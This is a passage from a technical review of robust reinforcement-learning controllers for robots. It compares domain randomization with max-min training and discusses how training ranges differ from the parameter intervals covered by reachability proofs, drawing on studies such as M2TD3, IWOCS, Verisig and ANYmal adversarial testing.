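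Max-min training raised the mean worst score for two masses from 57 to 356 but lowered average performance by 305 points. The standard error of the 356 is 132, which for ten training runs means a standard deviation of about 417. That is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1,000 with this mean, so most of the ten controllers must have had a worst score near 0 or near 1,000, and 356 hardly describes a typical one. The randomized controllers varied much less, with a standard error of 2, and all of them failed somewhere.

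Hopper controllers can fail badly in part of the range they were trained on. Controllers trained only at the nominal friction of 1.0 scored at least 2,840 at every tested value up to 2.0, but their worst score dropped to 400 when the test range was extended to 3.0. The failures almost certainly lie between 2.0 and 3.0. Including those values in training did little to prevent them, since the randomized controllers' worst score also fell, from 3,420 to 528.

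On the ant with three uncertain masses, controllers trained with randomization had a lower worst score than those trained without it, even though their average score was more than ten times as high.

These training ranges are much wider than the 2 to 20% margins that designers of real robots typically put on masses. The pendulum's pole mass runs from 0.2 to 6.3 times its nominal value, and one of the ant's leg masses goes up to 75 times nominal. The experiments therefore do not show how common such failures are within ±10% of nominal.

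### Training for the worst value

Max-min training has to search for the worst parameter value while the controller, and with it the worst value, keeps changing. The method of Tanabe and colleagues, M2TD3, uses a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from a state, a command and a set of parameter values. It also keeps five candidates for the worst value. After an initial phase of uniform draws, training repeats four steps:

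1. Run episodes with parameter values drawn near the candidates, favouring those that have recently been the worst.
2. Update the critic on the recorded experience.
3. Take the candidate with the lowest predicted return. Adjust the controller to raise this prediction, and move the candidate in the direction that lowers it.
4. Replace a candidate with a fresh random draw if it is too close to another one or is rarely the worst.

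Several candidate values are necessary because a controller trained against only one may become robust near that value and weak elsewhere. In the task with uncertain pole mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. On the half-cheetah, the worst friction value moved among about 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The range ends at 0.1 and 4.0, but 0.5 is close to the nominal value of 0.4, so testing only the ends could have missed the worst case.

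An older approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains the controller and an opponent in turn. Tanabe and colleagues show with a small example why this can go wrong. Take the function

y² − x² + αxy,

where the controller chooses x to make the value large and the opponent chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If they take turns and each responds perfectly, the controller sets x = (α/2)y and the opponent then sets y = −(α/2)x. Each round multiplies y by −α²/4, so for α above 2 the two swing further and further from the solution. In the experiments, controllers trained this way averaged only 421 on the pendulum with uncertain pole mass, far below the 734 of controllers trained at the nominal mass alone.

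M2TD3 changes both sides at once in small steps, but its results are also mixed. Its worst-case score was higher than randomization's on 13 of the 19 tasks and lower on the other six. Four of those six differences are small. The two larger ones are on the tasks that Tanabe and colleagues designed with smaller intervals. On the hopper with friction up to 2.0, the worst-case score was 3,420 for randomization and 2,880 for M2TD3. On the half-cheetah with friction up to 3.0, the scores were 6,760 and 5,270.

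A perfect optimiser could not produce this result, because the best max-min controller has, by definition, the highest worst-case score. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the max-min problem is harder to solve, so training ends with a poorer controller. If performance hardly varies across a small interval, a controller with a high average also has a high worst-case score. The randomized hopper fits this explanation, since its average of 3,440 is only 20 points above its worst score. Results from a softer version of their method, which weights the candidates by how often they have been the worst, also support it. This version had the better worst-case score on nine of the 19 tasks, even though its objective only approximates the max-min one.

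Randomized training is meant to maximise average performance, but it can also miss that optimum. On six tasks, including the hopper with friction up to 3.0, M2TD3, which does not optimise the average, had both a better average and a better worst case than randomized training.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five of the simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters, and again trained ten controllers per method. They rescaled the scores so that a controller trained at the nominal values scores 0 and M2TD3, the max-min method, scores 1. Randomization's gain over nominal training was about half of M2TD3's at the worst grid point (0.52) and much larger than M2TD3's on average (1.68).

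The contrast was sharpest on the ant. Controllers trained with randomization averaged 7,501 but scored about 20 at the worst combination, while M2TD3 averaged 5,577 and scored 2,323 at its worst. On the half-cheetah, randomization scored slightly higher even in the worst case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is so well balanced, even with altered masses and friction, that training for the worst case brings little benefit.

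Results varied greatly between training runs. The worst-case figure of 0.52 has a spread of 1.16, and the spread for the humanoid robot is 4.1. The raw scores also differ considerably from those in the 2022 study. For the ant with the same three mass ranges, M2TD3's worst score was 100 in the 2022 study and 2,323 in this one. Max-min training did better in both studies, but how much better evidently depends on the details of the simulation and training.

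*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) presents IWOCS, a method that does not train against an opponent. IWOCS starts with a randomized controller and searches the range for the plant on which that controller performs worst. It trains an ordinary controller for that plant, adds it to a collection, and searches for the worst plant again. In each state, the combined controller follows the member that predicts the lowest return. If no member was trained on similar states, it falls back on the randomized controller.

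On 11 tasks from the 2022 study, IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 1.88 on the same kind of scale, against 1.0 for M2TD3 and 0.70 for randomization. Two hopper tasks contribute more than half of IWOCS's total, and without them its average falls to 1.08. IWOCS beat randomization on only six of the 11 tasks, and on the ant with two uncertain masses it did worse than a controller trained at the nominal values.

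On the pendulum with two uncertain masses, IWOCS scored 2.82 at the worst grid point, which converts to a raw score of about 1,000, the maximum. It therefore kept the pole up at all 100 mass combinations, including those where the randomized controllers had scored as little as 57. This means the earlier failures were not due to a physical limit.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because IWOCS also uses several networks and a different learning algorithm. To decide whether a state is familiar, it also checks whether a model of each member's plant correctly predicted the latest step. This gives the combined controller some information about which plant it is driving, which a single network without memory lacks.

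### What a grid can miss

Apart from random error in the scores, the lowest score on a grid can only overstate the worst-case performance over the whole range, because the controller may do worse at values the grid skips. With ten pole masses between 1 and 31, neighbouring values are 3.3 apart, and the test would miss failures that occur only between two of them.

In the IWOCS study, all ten runs of the search for the worst humanoid first settled on a torso mass of 14.41 and a foot mass of 7.21. These appear to be the heaviest values on a grid that stops one step short of the upper limits of 16 and 8. If performance continues to fall as the masses rise, the true worst case lies in a part of the range the search never tried.

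Each grid score is also a mean over several episodes, so it can hide failures from a few initial states.

Like a grid, a learned search can miss a controller's failures. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) study attackers, which are networks that learn to disturb a controller's sensor readings. This is a different problem from uncertain plant parameters. They found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one controller often produce an ineffective attacker against another, so a controller can appear robust because the attackers were poorly tuned. They tested each controller against 2,328 attackers, while earlier work had typically used 30 to 200.

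### Evaluations since 2025

Newer experiments confirm that training that focuses on difficult plants can do better on them than plain randomization. *Fast and Robust* (2025) tests a method that selects harder parameter values for training. It uses three simulated tasks, including the moon lander of Mehta and colleagues. Averaged over the worst 10% of draws, the method's return beat that of ordinary average-case training by more than 8% on every task and by as much as 73% on the lander.

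*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains controllers on unfavourable trajectories produced by a generative model. When physical parameters were changed at test time, these controllers outperformed both those trained with plain randomization and those trained with M2TD3 in most of the simulated environments.

Two studies from 2026 examine the width of the training range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tests controllers on altered plants without further training. The controllers were trained either without randomization or with one of four increasingly wide ranges. When the test plants were centred on the nominal one, a narrow range often worked better than no randomization, but widening it further could undo part of the gain. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, the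 narrow range worked well with all three learning algorithms. The paper notes that a wider range exposes the controller to more plants but gives it less experience with each region.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow range, 0.201 m/s with the middle one and 0.265 m/s with the wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning were nearly the same for all three.

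A controller's performance across a range can also change during training. *Real-IKEA* (2026) tests saved versions of a robot manipulation controller at three levels of joint resistance. Success rates varied widely between versions, and controllers that had adapted too closely to particular dynamics often failed at the highest resistance. One saved version succeeded nearly 100% of the time at all three levels. Choosing the best version is a low-effort way to improve a controller. Lee recommends testing controllers both at the nominal values and at parameter settings and delays not used in training.

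### A controller that worked best outside its range

A learned controller for a small two-wheeled balancing robot worked well far outside its training range but lost some of its margin near the nominal values (Kawachi, 2025, *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*). Kawachi trained the controller, a neural network, on a simplified model of the robot. Training sampled the total mass between 0.2 and 0.8 kg, around a nominal 0.4 kg, and the length and friction coefficients between half and twice their nominal values. Instead of reinforcement learning, Kawachi used the known plant equations to calculate directly how each network weight affected the tracking error.

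Kawachi then tested the network in simulation over a wide range of masses. It stabilised many more plants than a conventional controller with fixed gains. But the loss, which here measured the remaining angular speed, was lowest at a total mass of about 2.0 kg, two and a half times that of the heaviest plant in training. The region of stable plants had also narrowed around the nominal point, which now lay near the region's edge. According to Kawachi, heavy plants are easier to balance, so training on an average favours behaviour that suits them over behaviour that suits the real robot's mass.

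On the hardware, the randomized network kept the robot upright, but the robot shook persistently at about 5 Hz. Its angular speed exceeded 5 rad/s, while under the conventional controller it almost always stayed within 2.5 rad/s. Simulation had predicted the opposite ranking, with the randomized network settling fastest.

Kawachi traced the oscillation to the controller reacting too strongly to angular speed. Trials on the robot had shown that the gain on angular speed works from 1.3 up to a limit somewhere between 2 and 3. The randomized network's equivalent gain fluctuated between about 1 and 4 during training. Kawachi then added a penalty that held the network's gains close to the measured ones. This gain stayed below 2, the masses at which the network performed best in simulation moved back towards the nominal ones, and the oscillation disappeared. The resulting controller settled about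 as fast as the well-tuned conventional one.

These results come from one robot, and the hardware test changed more than the training method. Kawachi used a different correction factor for the motor force with each controller. The time between commands also varied from 10 to 30 ms on the robot, but was 10 ms in simulation. These differences do not affect the simulated map, so it is the better evidence that a controller's robust set can be centred somewhere other than its training range.

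### Disturbances that change over time

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested controllers trained with randomization for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained networks to find sequences of pushes, sensor errors and steering commands that make the robot fall. These sequences change from moment to moment, so a fall under one of them does not show that the controller fails at any fixed mass or friction coefficient.

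In one simulated experiment, a walking controller was trained with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood larger pushes than a controller trained without random pushes, but a learned sequence of pushes, also limited to 100 N, toppled it. There are so many possible sequences that random draws rarely come near the dangerous ones.

Random testing can also miss failures. Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests with random pushes on a simpler controller, and the robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. By the formula for tests without a failure, the probability of a fall under such pushes is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a learned sequence of pushes with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. People did little better than random pushes. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had five minutes with a joystick, only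 three made the robot fall.

A much stronger controller, which had helped a team win an underground robotics competition, was also vulnerable. Errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own tilt, combined with misleading steering commands, destabilised it in simulation and on the real robot, but errors of up to 2 degrees did not. The larger errors are realistic, because the robot's estimates can be wrong by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor. Within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, pushes, tilt errors or commands alone did not topple the robot, but any two together did, so tests that vary one quantity at a time would have missed this weakness.

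Shi and colleagues then trained the controller further, replacing the random disturbances with learned attacks in 5% of cases. New attackers could no longer topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s on each of four terrains, so the added protection barely affected ordinary walking.

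## Why do training ranges and certified intervals differ in practice?

A training range and a certified interval can contain the same numbers but describe different plants, because the simulator and the proof rarely use the same equations. Mass usually appears in both, but contact friction and delay are often missing from the verified equations. When they are missing, no choice of interval can make the two ranges match.

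The humanoid controller of Wang and colleagues is a good test case because its training range includes all three. The table shows what its main random quantities would become in a reachability proof.

| Quantity | In the simulator | In a reachability proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and inertia | Constants in the equations of motion | Extra states that never change, in smooth equations |
| Gains of the joint controllers | Constants in a fast low-level loop | Extra constant states that multiply joint angles and speeds |
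| Contact friction | A limit that the contact solver enforces approximately | Separate equations for open, sticking and sliding contacts |
| Delay | A queue of past commands | Past commands as extra states, with a switch inside the control period |

### Mass and inertia

In the quadrotor benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the mass appears once, as a divisor of the thrust. The moments of inertia appear in the equations for rotation, such as

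rate of change of roll rate = ((Jy − Jz) / Jx) × pitch rate × yaw rate + roll torque / Jx.

Both expressions vary smoothly with the constants, so the extra-state construction applies directly.

Problems arise when a simulator independently varies quantities that are physically linked, as *GzDRL* does with its separate factors for mass and inertia. A moment of inertia is the sum of mass times squared distance from an axis, so Jx + Jy can never be less than Jz for a rigid body, and the two are nearly equal for a flat one. The benchmark's quadrotor is nearly flat, with Jx + Jy = 0.108 and Jz = 0.104. Varying each moment independently by 2% is enough to include an impossible body, with Jx + Jy = 0.1058 and Jz = 0.1061. A proof that covers all combinations in these ranges is still valid, but an attempt to prove the property may fail because of a body that cannot exist.

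The cart-and-pole benchmark shows a larger effect. Apart from friction at the pivot, the pole's angular acceleration is

m l (g sin θ − a cos θ) / I,

where m is the pole's mass, l its length, θ its angle from upright, a the cart's acceleration and I the pole's moment of inertia. The benchmark makes I proportional to m l². If I follows the mass, m cancels, and a pole that is 20% heavier falls just as fast. If a simulator raises m and leaves I alone, the pole's angular acceleration rises by 20%. "Mass 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal" therefore describes two different families of plants. Wang and colleagues list a range for the mass of each link but none for its inertia, so their published range does not settle which family their controller trained on.

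The joint gains are also smooth constants, but they involve the low-level interface, which runs at 200 Hz, four times the rate of the G1's network. A faithful proof would have to model both rates.

### Friction and contact

The word "friction" has two meanings in these studies. In the competition's pendulum benchmarks, it is a torque proportional to speed, and the organisers set its coefficient to zero. For the humanoid, it is Coulomb friction, which limits the sideways force at a foot to the coefficient μ times the force pressing the foot down. The foot sticks until the sideways force reaches this limit, then slides. None of the 12 competition benchmarks includes this kind of contact, so their equations have no parameter to which "friction 0.5 to 1.25" could apply.

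Contact also makes the plant switch between modes. The gap between foot and floor cannot be negative, the floor can only push, and it pushes only when the gap is zero. Each contact point is therefore open, sticking or sliding, and each case has its own equations. With eight contact points, four under each foot, there are up to 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, although the geometry excludes many of them. When a computed set crosses a boundary between modes, the tool must follow the states on both sides.

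A simulator avoids this branching by solving for one set of contact forces at each time step, and the solution depends on the solver as well as on μ. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) reviews how common simulators relax the laws of contact and finds that some of these approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. One such approximation changes the shape of the friction limit. Under Coulomb's law, the maximum sideways force is the same in every direction, so the limit is a circle, or a cone once the pressing force varies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that PhysX and several other engines replace the cone with a pyramid, which biases friction towards the corners. With a four-sided pyramid whose corners touch the cone, the limit is lower by a factor of √2 in the weakest directions, where a μ range of 0.5 to 1.25 acts like 0.35 to 0.88.

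*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compares three other engines:

- Drake treats contact as a stiff spring and damper with smoothed friction, so the forces are a function of the state.
- MuJoCo solves a simplified, convex optimisation problem, which is fast but can produce unphysical effects during slipping.
- Bullet's solver may stop at a fixed number of iterations and return an unfinished answer.

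Drake's version would be the easiest to copy into a reachability tool because it can be written as ordinary equations. In Bullet, the effective friction can depend on the iteration limit. The time step also matters, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found no engine paper that states a default.

The same friction coefficient can produce visibly different motion in different solvers. *A Splitting Architecture for Exact Reduced Coulomb Friction* (2026) places a cube on a slope of about 26.6 degrees, where Coulomb's law predicts sliding if μ is below 0.5. Two solvers that aim for the exact law kept the cube in steady contact with the slope at every coefficient tested. In MuJoCo, the cube lost sustained contact and drifted, and at μ = 0.4 it travelled farther than in the other two solvers. The paper attributes this to MuJoCo's convex simplification, which lifts sliding objects slightly off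 the surface.

Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much such differences matter for a trained controller. They trained in Isaac Gym, which uses PhysX, and also tested in MuJoCo, which they consider closer to reality. A general controller trained without their specialised steps succeeded on 88.7% of motions in Isaac Gym but only 33.0% in MuJoCo. Their full method, which also used data from the real robot, succeeded on 89.6% in Isaac Gym and 66.8% in MuJoCo. The whole simulator changed between tests, so contact may explain only part of the drop.

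Some proofs do include contact. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the plant as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + D λ(t) + z,

where λ contains the contact forces and z is a constant. Each force is paired with a quantity such as the gap; neither may be negative, and at least one of the two must be zero. The output of a ReLU neuron satisfies a condition of the same form: the output and the output minus the input are never negative, and one of them is always zero. The network and the contacts therefore merge into one larger system, and matrix inequalities can then prove it stable.

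The paper's examples include friction models in which one state can lead to several next states. The proof covers every possible next state, whereas a simulator's solver picks one. But the method uses fixed matrices, and standard friction models put the friction coefficient μ inside a matrix, so certifying μ from 0.5 to 1.25 would require extending the method to uncertain matrices. Even then, it would prove stability but not compute a reachable set to compare with a safe region.

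### Delay

A proof without delay can be badly wrong about a plant that has one. Suppose the command in the worked example takes effect one step late:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − bk x(t−1).

The stability condition changes from 0.2 < bk < 2.2 to 0.2 < bk < 1. A two-step delay lowers the upper limit to about 0.566. The table shows how the delay changes the robust set for k = 1.1.

| Delay | Robust set for b | Share of the certified interval [0.2, 1.95] that is unstable |
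|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 to 2.0 | 0% |
| One step | 0.182 to 0.909 | 59% |
| Two steps | 0.182 to 0.515 | 82% |

At b = 1, near the middle of the certified interval, a one-step delay makes the state oscillate and grow by about 5% per step. The original proof is correct for its own equations but does not apply to this plant.

Certifying the humanoid's delay range of 20 to 40 ms would mean covering delays of one to two control periods, each 20 ms long. If the delay is 20 + δ ms, the plant follows the command from two periods ago for the first δ ms of each period, then the command from one period ago for the remaining 20 − δ ms. The proof must therefore include both past commands as states and account for the unknown switching time δ. The G1 has 23 controlled joints, so the past commands alone add 46 states, compared with 12 states in total for the quadrotor benchmark.

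Existing tools already contain part of this construction. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) adds the current command to the plant's state for one control period, because the command stays constant while the plant moves. Keeping the command there for another period or two would represent a delay of whole periods. A delay that ends partway through a period also requires modeling the switch to the new command within that period.

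In continuous time, a delayed plant's future depends on its history over the whole delay. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) computes outer and inner bounds on the reachable sets of such plants under disturbances. For neural controllers, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) includes human delay in a collision-avoidance example.

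*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* goes further in one respect, because its stability certificate holds for constant delays of any length. But its assumptions exclude many robots. Its two matrix checks rely on the property that raising one state never slows the growth of another, and this must also hold for delayed states. If the command is the plant's only delayed term, the controller therefore cannot oppose the state at all, so the method cannot certify a controller that stabilises an unstable plant. In the worked example, no fixed gain could have a certificate of this kind, because none keeps the system stable at delays of five steps or more.

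Delays can also vary at random, such as when a robot sends its sensor data to a remote computer. Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (*Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, 2023) build a monitor that lists the safe actions for each delayed observation, given the expected and maximum network delay. The robot then satisfies its safety constraints with a chosen probability. This guarantee is closer to a training range because it depends on the distribution of delays. But it covers the controller together with the monitor, and the controller alone may be unsafe.

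Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, study stability when a neural controller samples the plant at irregular times. Most other analyses assume a fixed period, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. They also note that issuing commands more often usually improves control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe.

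ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Earlier work had verified it with one command per second, so that the aircraft rolls 5 m between commands. They instead let the command change continuously, and replace the network with simple linear models plus a bound on the error. Neither analysis covers the rates in between, such as 10 or 50 commands per second.

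### What matching numbers leave out

Even if a proof included every quantity in the training range, with the same end points, training would still put very different weights on different parts of the range of parameter combinations. Suppose a robot has 25 links of equal mass, and the simulator draws each link's mass independently from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal. High and low draws largely cancel, so the total mass stays within about 5% of nominal in 95% of episodes and is more than 10% too high in fewer than one in 100,000. The certificate would have to cover a robot that is 20% too heavy, which training would practically never produce. If the real uncertainty is a heavy payload or a wrong density for the whole body, independent draws prepare the controller poorly for it.

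Run length can also differ. The competition's cart-and-pole proof covers 500 control periods, whereas one demonstration by Wang and colleagues lasts about 135 seconds, or 6,750 periods. Training episodes may be shorter than either. If a controller lets the system slowly lose its balance, it can pass a short test or satisfy a short specification before the system falls.

Training and certification can also cover different initial states. The quadrotor benchmark varies the initial positions and velocities but sets the initial angles and rotation rates to exactly zero. A training episode or a real flight may start with the quadrotor tilted or spinning. Adding those states to the proof could make it fail, even if the parameter interval stayed the same.

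Sensor noise is usually random in training but bounded in proofs. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes both measurement noise and disturbances to the plant, and applies its method to a quadrotor. If a sensor's errors are independent and Gaussian, about 0.27% of readings have an error larger than three standard deviations. At 50 readings a second, roughly three out of four ten-second runs contain at least one such error, and a proof that assumes a three-standard-deviation bound does not apply to those runs.

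Controllers with memory are even harder to certify. Wang and colleagues' final controller takes its last ten observations as input, each with at least 72 numbers for the robot's rotation, joint positions, joint speeds and previous command. It therefore has at least 720 inputs, while no controller in the 2026 competition has more than 12. A proof would have to treat the nine earlier observations as extra states.

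Storing those observations as intervals would also lose the link between a robot's mass and its history, which the controller needs to adapt. The proof must then cover cases where the controller has adapted to the wrong plant, even if those cases could never occur.

### A verified racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained and verified neural networks for a small racing car, then tested them on the real car. The car drives through hallways with right-angled turns at a constant throttle. It senses the walls with LiDAR, which measures distance by laser, and the network sets the steering angle ten times a second. The proof covers a seven-second run through one turn, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. The specification requires that the car never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

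The plant model's four states are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. Ivanov and colleagues measured the model's constants and gave each a single value, so the certificate covers no interval of plant parameters. The model omits mass and tyre friction because it assumes that the car goes where its wheels point.

That assumption still implies a limit on friction. At the top speed of 2.4 m/s and the largest steering angle of 15 degrees, the modelled car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 m. Its sideways acceleration is then 3.4 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.35. On a more slippery floor the car would slide and the proof would not apply, although friction does not appear in the certificate. The model also leaves out delay. With a delay of one control period, the car would travel 24 cm before a command took effect, which is most of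 the 0.3 m safety distance.

The training reward also differed from the specification. The network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 points for a crash, which equaled the reward for one second of safe driving. Except in turns, it also lost points for large steering angles. The reward did not penalize driving 10 cm from a wall, although this violates the specification.

The LiDAR was the main obstacle to verification. A full scan has 1,081 rays, and the equation for each ray depends on which wall it hits. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the tool must analyze both cases. When a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small error in heading causes a large error in distance.

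Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained networks that use only 21, 41 or 61 rays, and split the 20 cm starting range into pieces of 0.5 cm or less. Their tool, Verisig, verified ten of the 12 networks with 21 rays; the study's 2019 preprint had reported seven. Of the two networks with 41 rays, Verisig handled only the smaller one, and two of its 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. It verified neither network with 61 rays. Most of the time went into analysing the plant and the sensor model, and only about a tenth into analysing the neural network.

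The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the 21-ray networks, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the unmodified hallway. The table groups the networks by how finely the tool had to split the starting range.

| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
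| Verified only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the reflections covered, about 91% of runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the two unverified networks did as well as the verified ones. The test was also less strict than the specification, since a run counted as safe if the car came closer than 0.3 m to a wall without hitting it.

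In the unmodified hallway, only 60% of runs were safe, and one verified network crashed in all ten of its runs. Laser rays that bounced off shiny surfaces returned no nearby distance, so the network's input showed open space in that direction. No interval for the car's mass or friction would have covered this fault. The seven networks that were easiest to verify performed best, but six of them were trained with the same algorithm, which may explain the difference.

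Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. Four networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, similar to their 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of ten on the real car. The researchers could therefore model the missing fault once they had seen it, but they could not train a network that coped with it. Adding the fault to the training range would therefore not have been enough.

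### Reachable sets on a Jackal robot

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, report reachable sets for a navigation controller in simulation and on a real robot. These sets bound only the controller's commands, not the robot's motion from one control period to the next, so the figures do not directly test whether a certificate transfers.

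The controller reads LiDAR distances, the direction and distance of the goal, and its own previous command, then sets a forward speed and a turning rate. For each state along a recorded run, the tool POLAR allows every input to be wrong by up to 0.01 and computes guaranteed bounds on the two commands. He and colleagues then take the lowest, middle and highest value of each command, simulate the nine combinations for one control interval, and count the state as safe if none leads to a collision. They note that this check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". It covers only one interval at a time and leaves out all the commands between the nine.

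The table compares the simulation with 500 trials on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal.

| Measure | Simulation | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States counted as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Width of the set of forward speeds | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| Width of the set of turning rates | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

He and colleagues take the similar widths as a sign that the controller's behaviour carries over from the simulated robot, a TurtleBot3, to the real robot, which was a different model. But the widths depend only on the network, the assumed input error and the states visited. They do not depend on the robot's mass, wheel friction or motor delay, so they could hardly reveal an error in any of these. For the same reason, the share of safe states stayed at 99% while collisions became almost five times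 as common. Even in the Jackal runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states passed the safety check.

The allowed input error of 0.01 matches a noise setting from the training algorithm, and He and colleagues do not derive it from measurements of the Jackal's sensors. One of the controller's inputs acts as a memory. It is a budget that changes during a run as the robot gets too close to obstacles, but the analysis holds it at its starting value. The bounds on the commands therefore depend on a fixed budget and an assumed sensor error, and they contain no plant parameter that could be compared with a training range.

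## How can the two ranges be made to agree?

A certificate is useful if it covers every parameter value the real machine may have and its equations describe the machine's behaviour. The available procedures are to retrain the controller, enlarge the uncertainty in the model, or accept a weaker guarantee. Researchers have tried each on only a few systems.

### Returning counterexamples to training

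The most direct procedure trains a controller on a wide range and then tries to certify it on the smaller set of values that measurements support:

1. Train the controller on the wide range.
2. Measure the plant and write down the parameter values that fit the measurements.
3. Try to prove the specification on this measured set, splitting any cell where the proof fails.
4. In the cells that still fail, search by simulation for a parameter value and an initial state at which the controller violates the specification.
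5. Add these counterexamples to the training cases, retrain, and start the proof again.

Step 4 distinguishes bad controllers from loose enclosures. More splitting may help if the simulation shows no violation, but it will not help if the simulation shows one.

Suppose measurements put the actuator strength b of the worked example between 0.15 and 1.5, and the trained gain is k = 1.1. A tool that tracks the relation between command and state can halve the interval, prove the upper half, and repeat on the lower half. After five halvings, the proof covers everything above 0.192. In the remaining interval, a simulation at b = 0.15 shows the state growing by 3.5% per step, which is a real counterexample. Retraining must then find a gain between 1.33 and 1.47. With k = 1.4, for instance, the closed-loop factor runs from 0.99 to −0.9, and the proof covers the whole measured range.

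The new gain fails on about 21% of the original training range of [0.1, 1.9], up from 4.5%, because it overshoots with strong actuators. An average over the wide range would heavily penalize the only gains that can be certified on the measured set, so retraining must also give the measured set more weight.

The loop may never finish. If the measured set were [0.1, 1.9], no fixed gain would work, and each round of retraining would fix the controller at one end of the interval and break it at the other. Retraining can also make cells fail that had already passed, so the proof has to start again each time.

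Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, reduce this repetition by dividing the state space into cells and training a small network for each cell or group of cells. Before training, they compute which cells the plant can reach in one step under each group of possible control laws and discard the groups that could lead to an obstacle. During training, they adjust the weights so that each network stays within a safe group, which makes the controller safe by construction. Reaching the goal still needs a separate check, but a failed check may require retraining only some of the networks. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle, with known plant equations. An unknown mass would make the method harder to apply, because the controller cannot observe the mass and each network would have to be safe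 for all its possible values.

Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum example, which has a certified interval of torque factors, is a small case of counterexample training, although the training did not start from a controller trained on a wider range.

### Fitting the uncertainty to recorded behaviour

Measurements do not always yield a parameter interval. Set-membership identification assumes a bound on the measurement error and keeps only the parameter values consistent with every measurement. Suppose the error is at most 0.05. If a command of 1 adds 1.10 to the next state, b must lie between 1.05 and 1.15. If a command of 0.5 adds 0.45, b must lie between 0.8 and 1.0, so no value fits both measurements. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, cite work on real robot arms where this happened often, so engineers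 had to raise the assumed error by hand.

Reachset conformance does not require one constant value to explain all the data. It adds uncertainty to a model until the model's reachable set contains every recorded output at the time it occurred. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, do this in four steps:

1. Take a nominal model, which may be nonlinear.
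2. Run the machine through test cases, each with a planned initial state and sequence of inputs, and record the outputs.
3. Choose shapes for the sets that bound the errors in the initial state, the inputs and the model equations.
4. Scale these sets with a linear program, which makes the reachable sets as small as possible while still accounting for every recording.

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to its target. If a conformant model cannot reach an unsafe output, neither can the machine. But conformance requires the model to cover everything the machine can do, and recordings show only a sample. Lützow and colleagues therefore bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model, without assuming a particular distribution. The result for the real machine then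 combines a proof about the model with a statistical statement about the model's coverage. In tests on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than the alternatives, with reachable sets of similar or smaller size.

A conformant set is usually not a parameter interval. In the worked example, let the nominal model be

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

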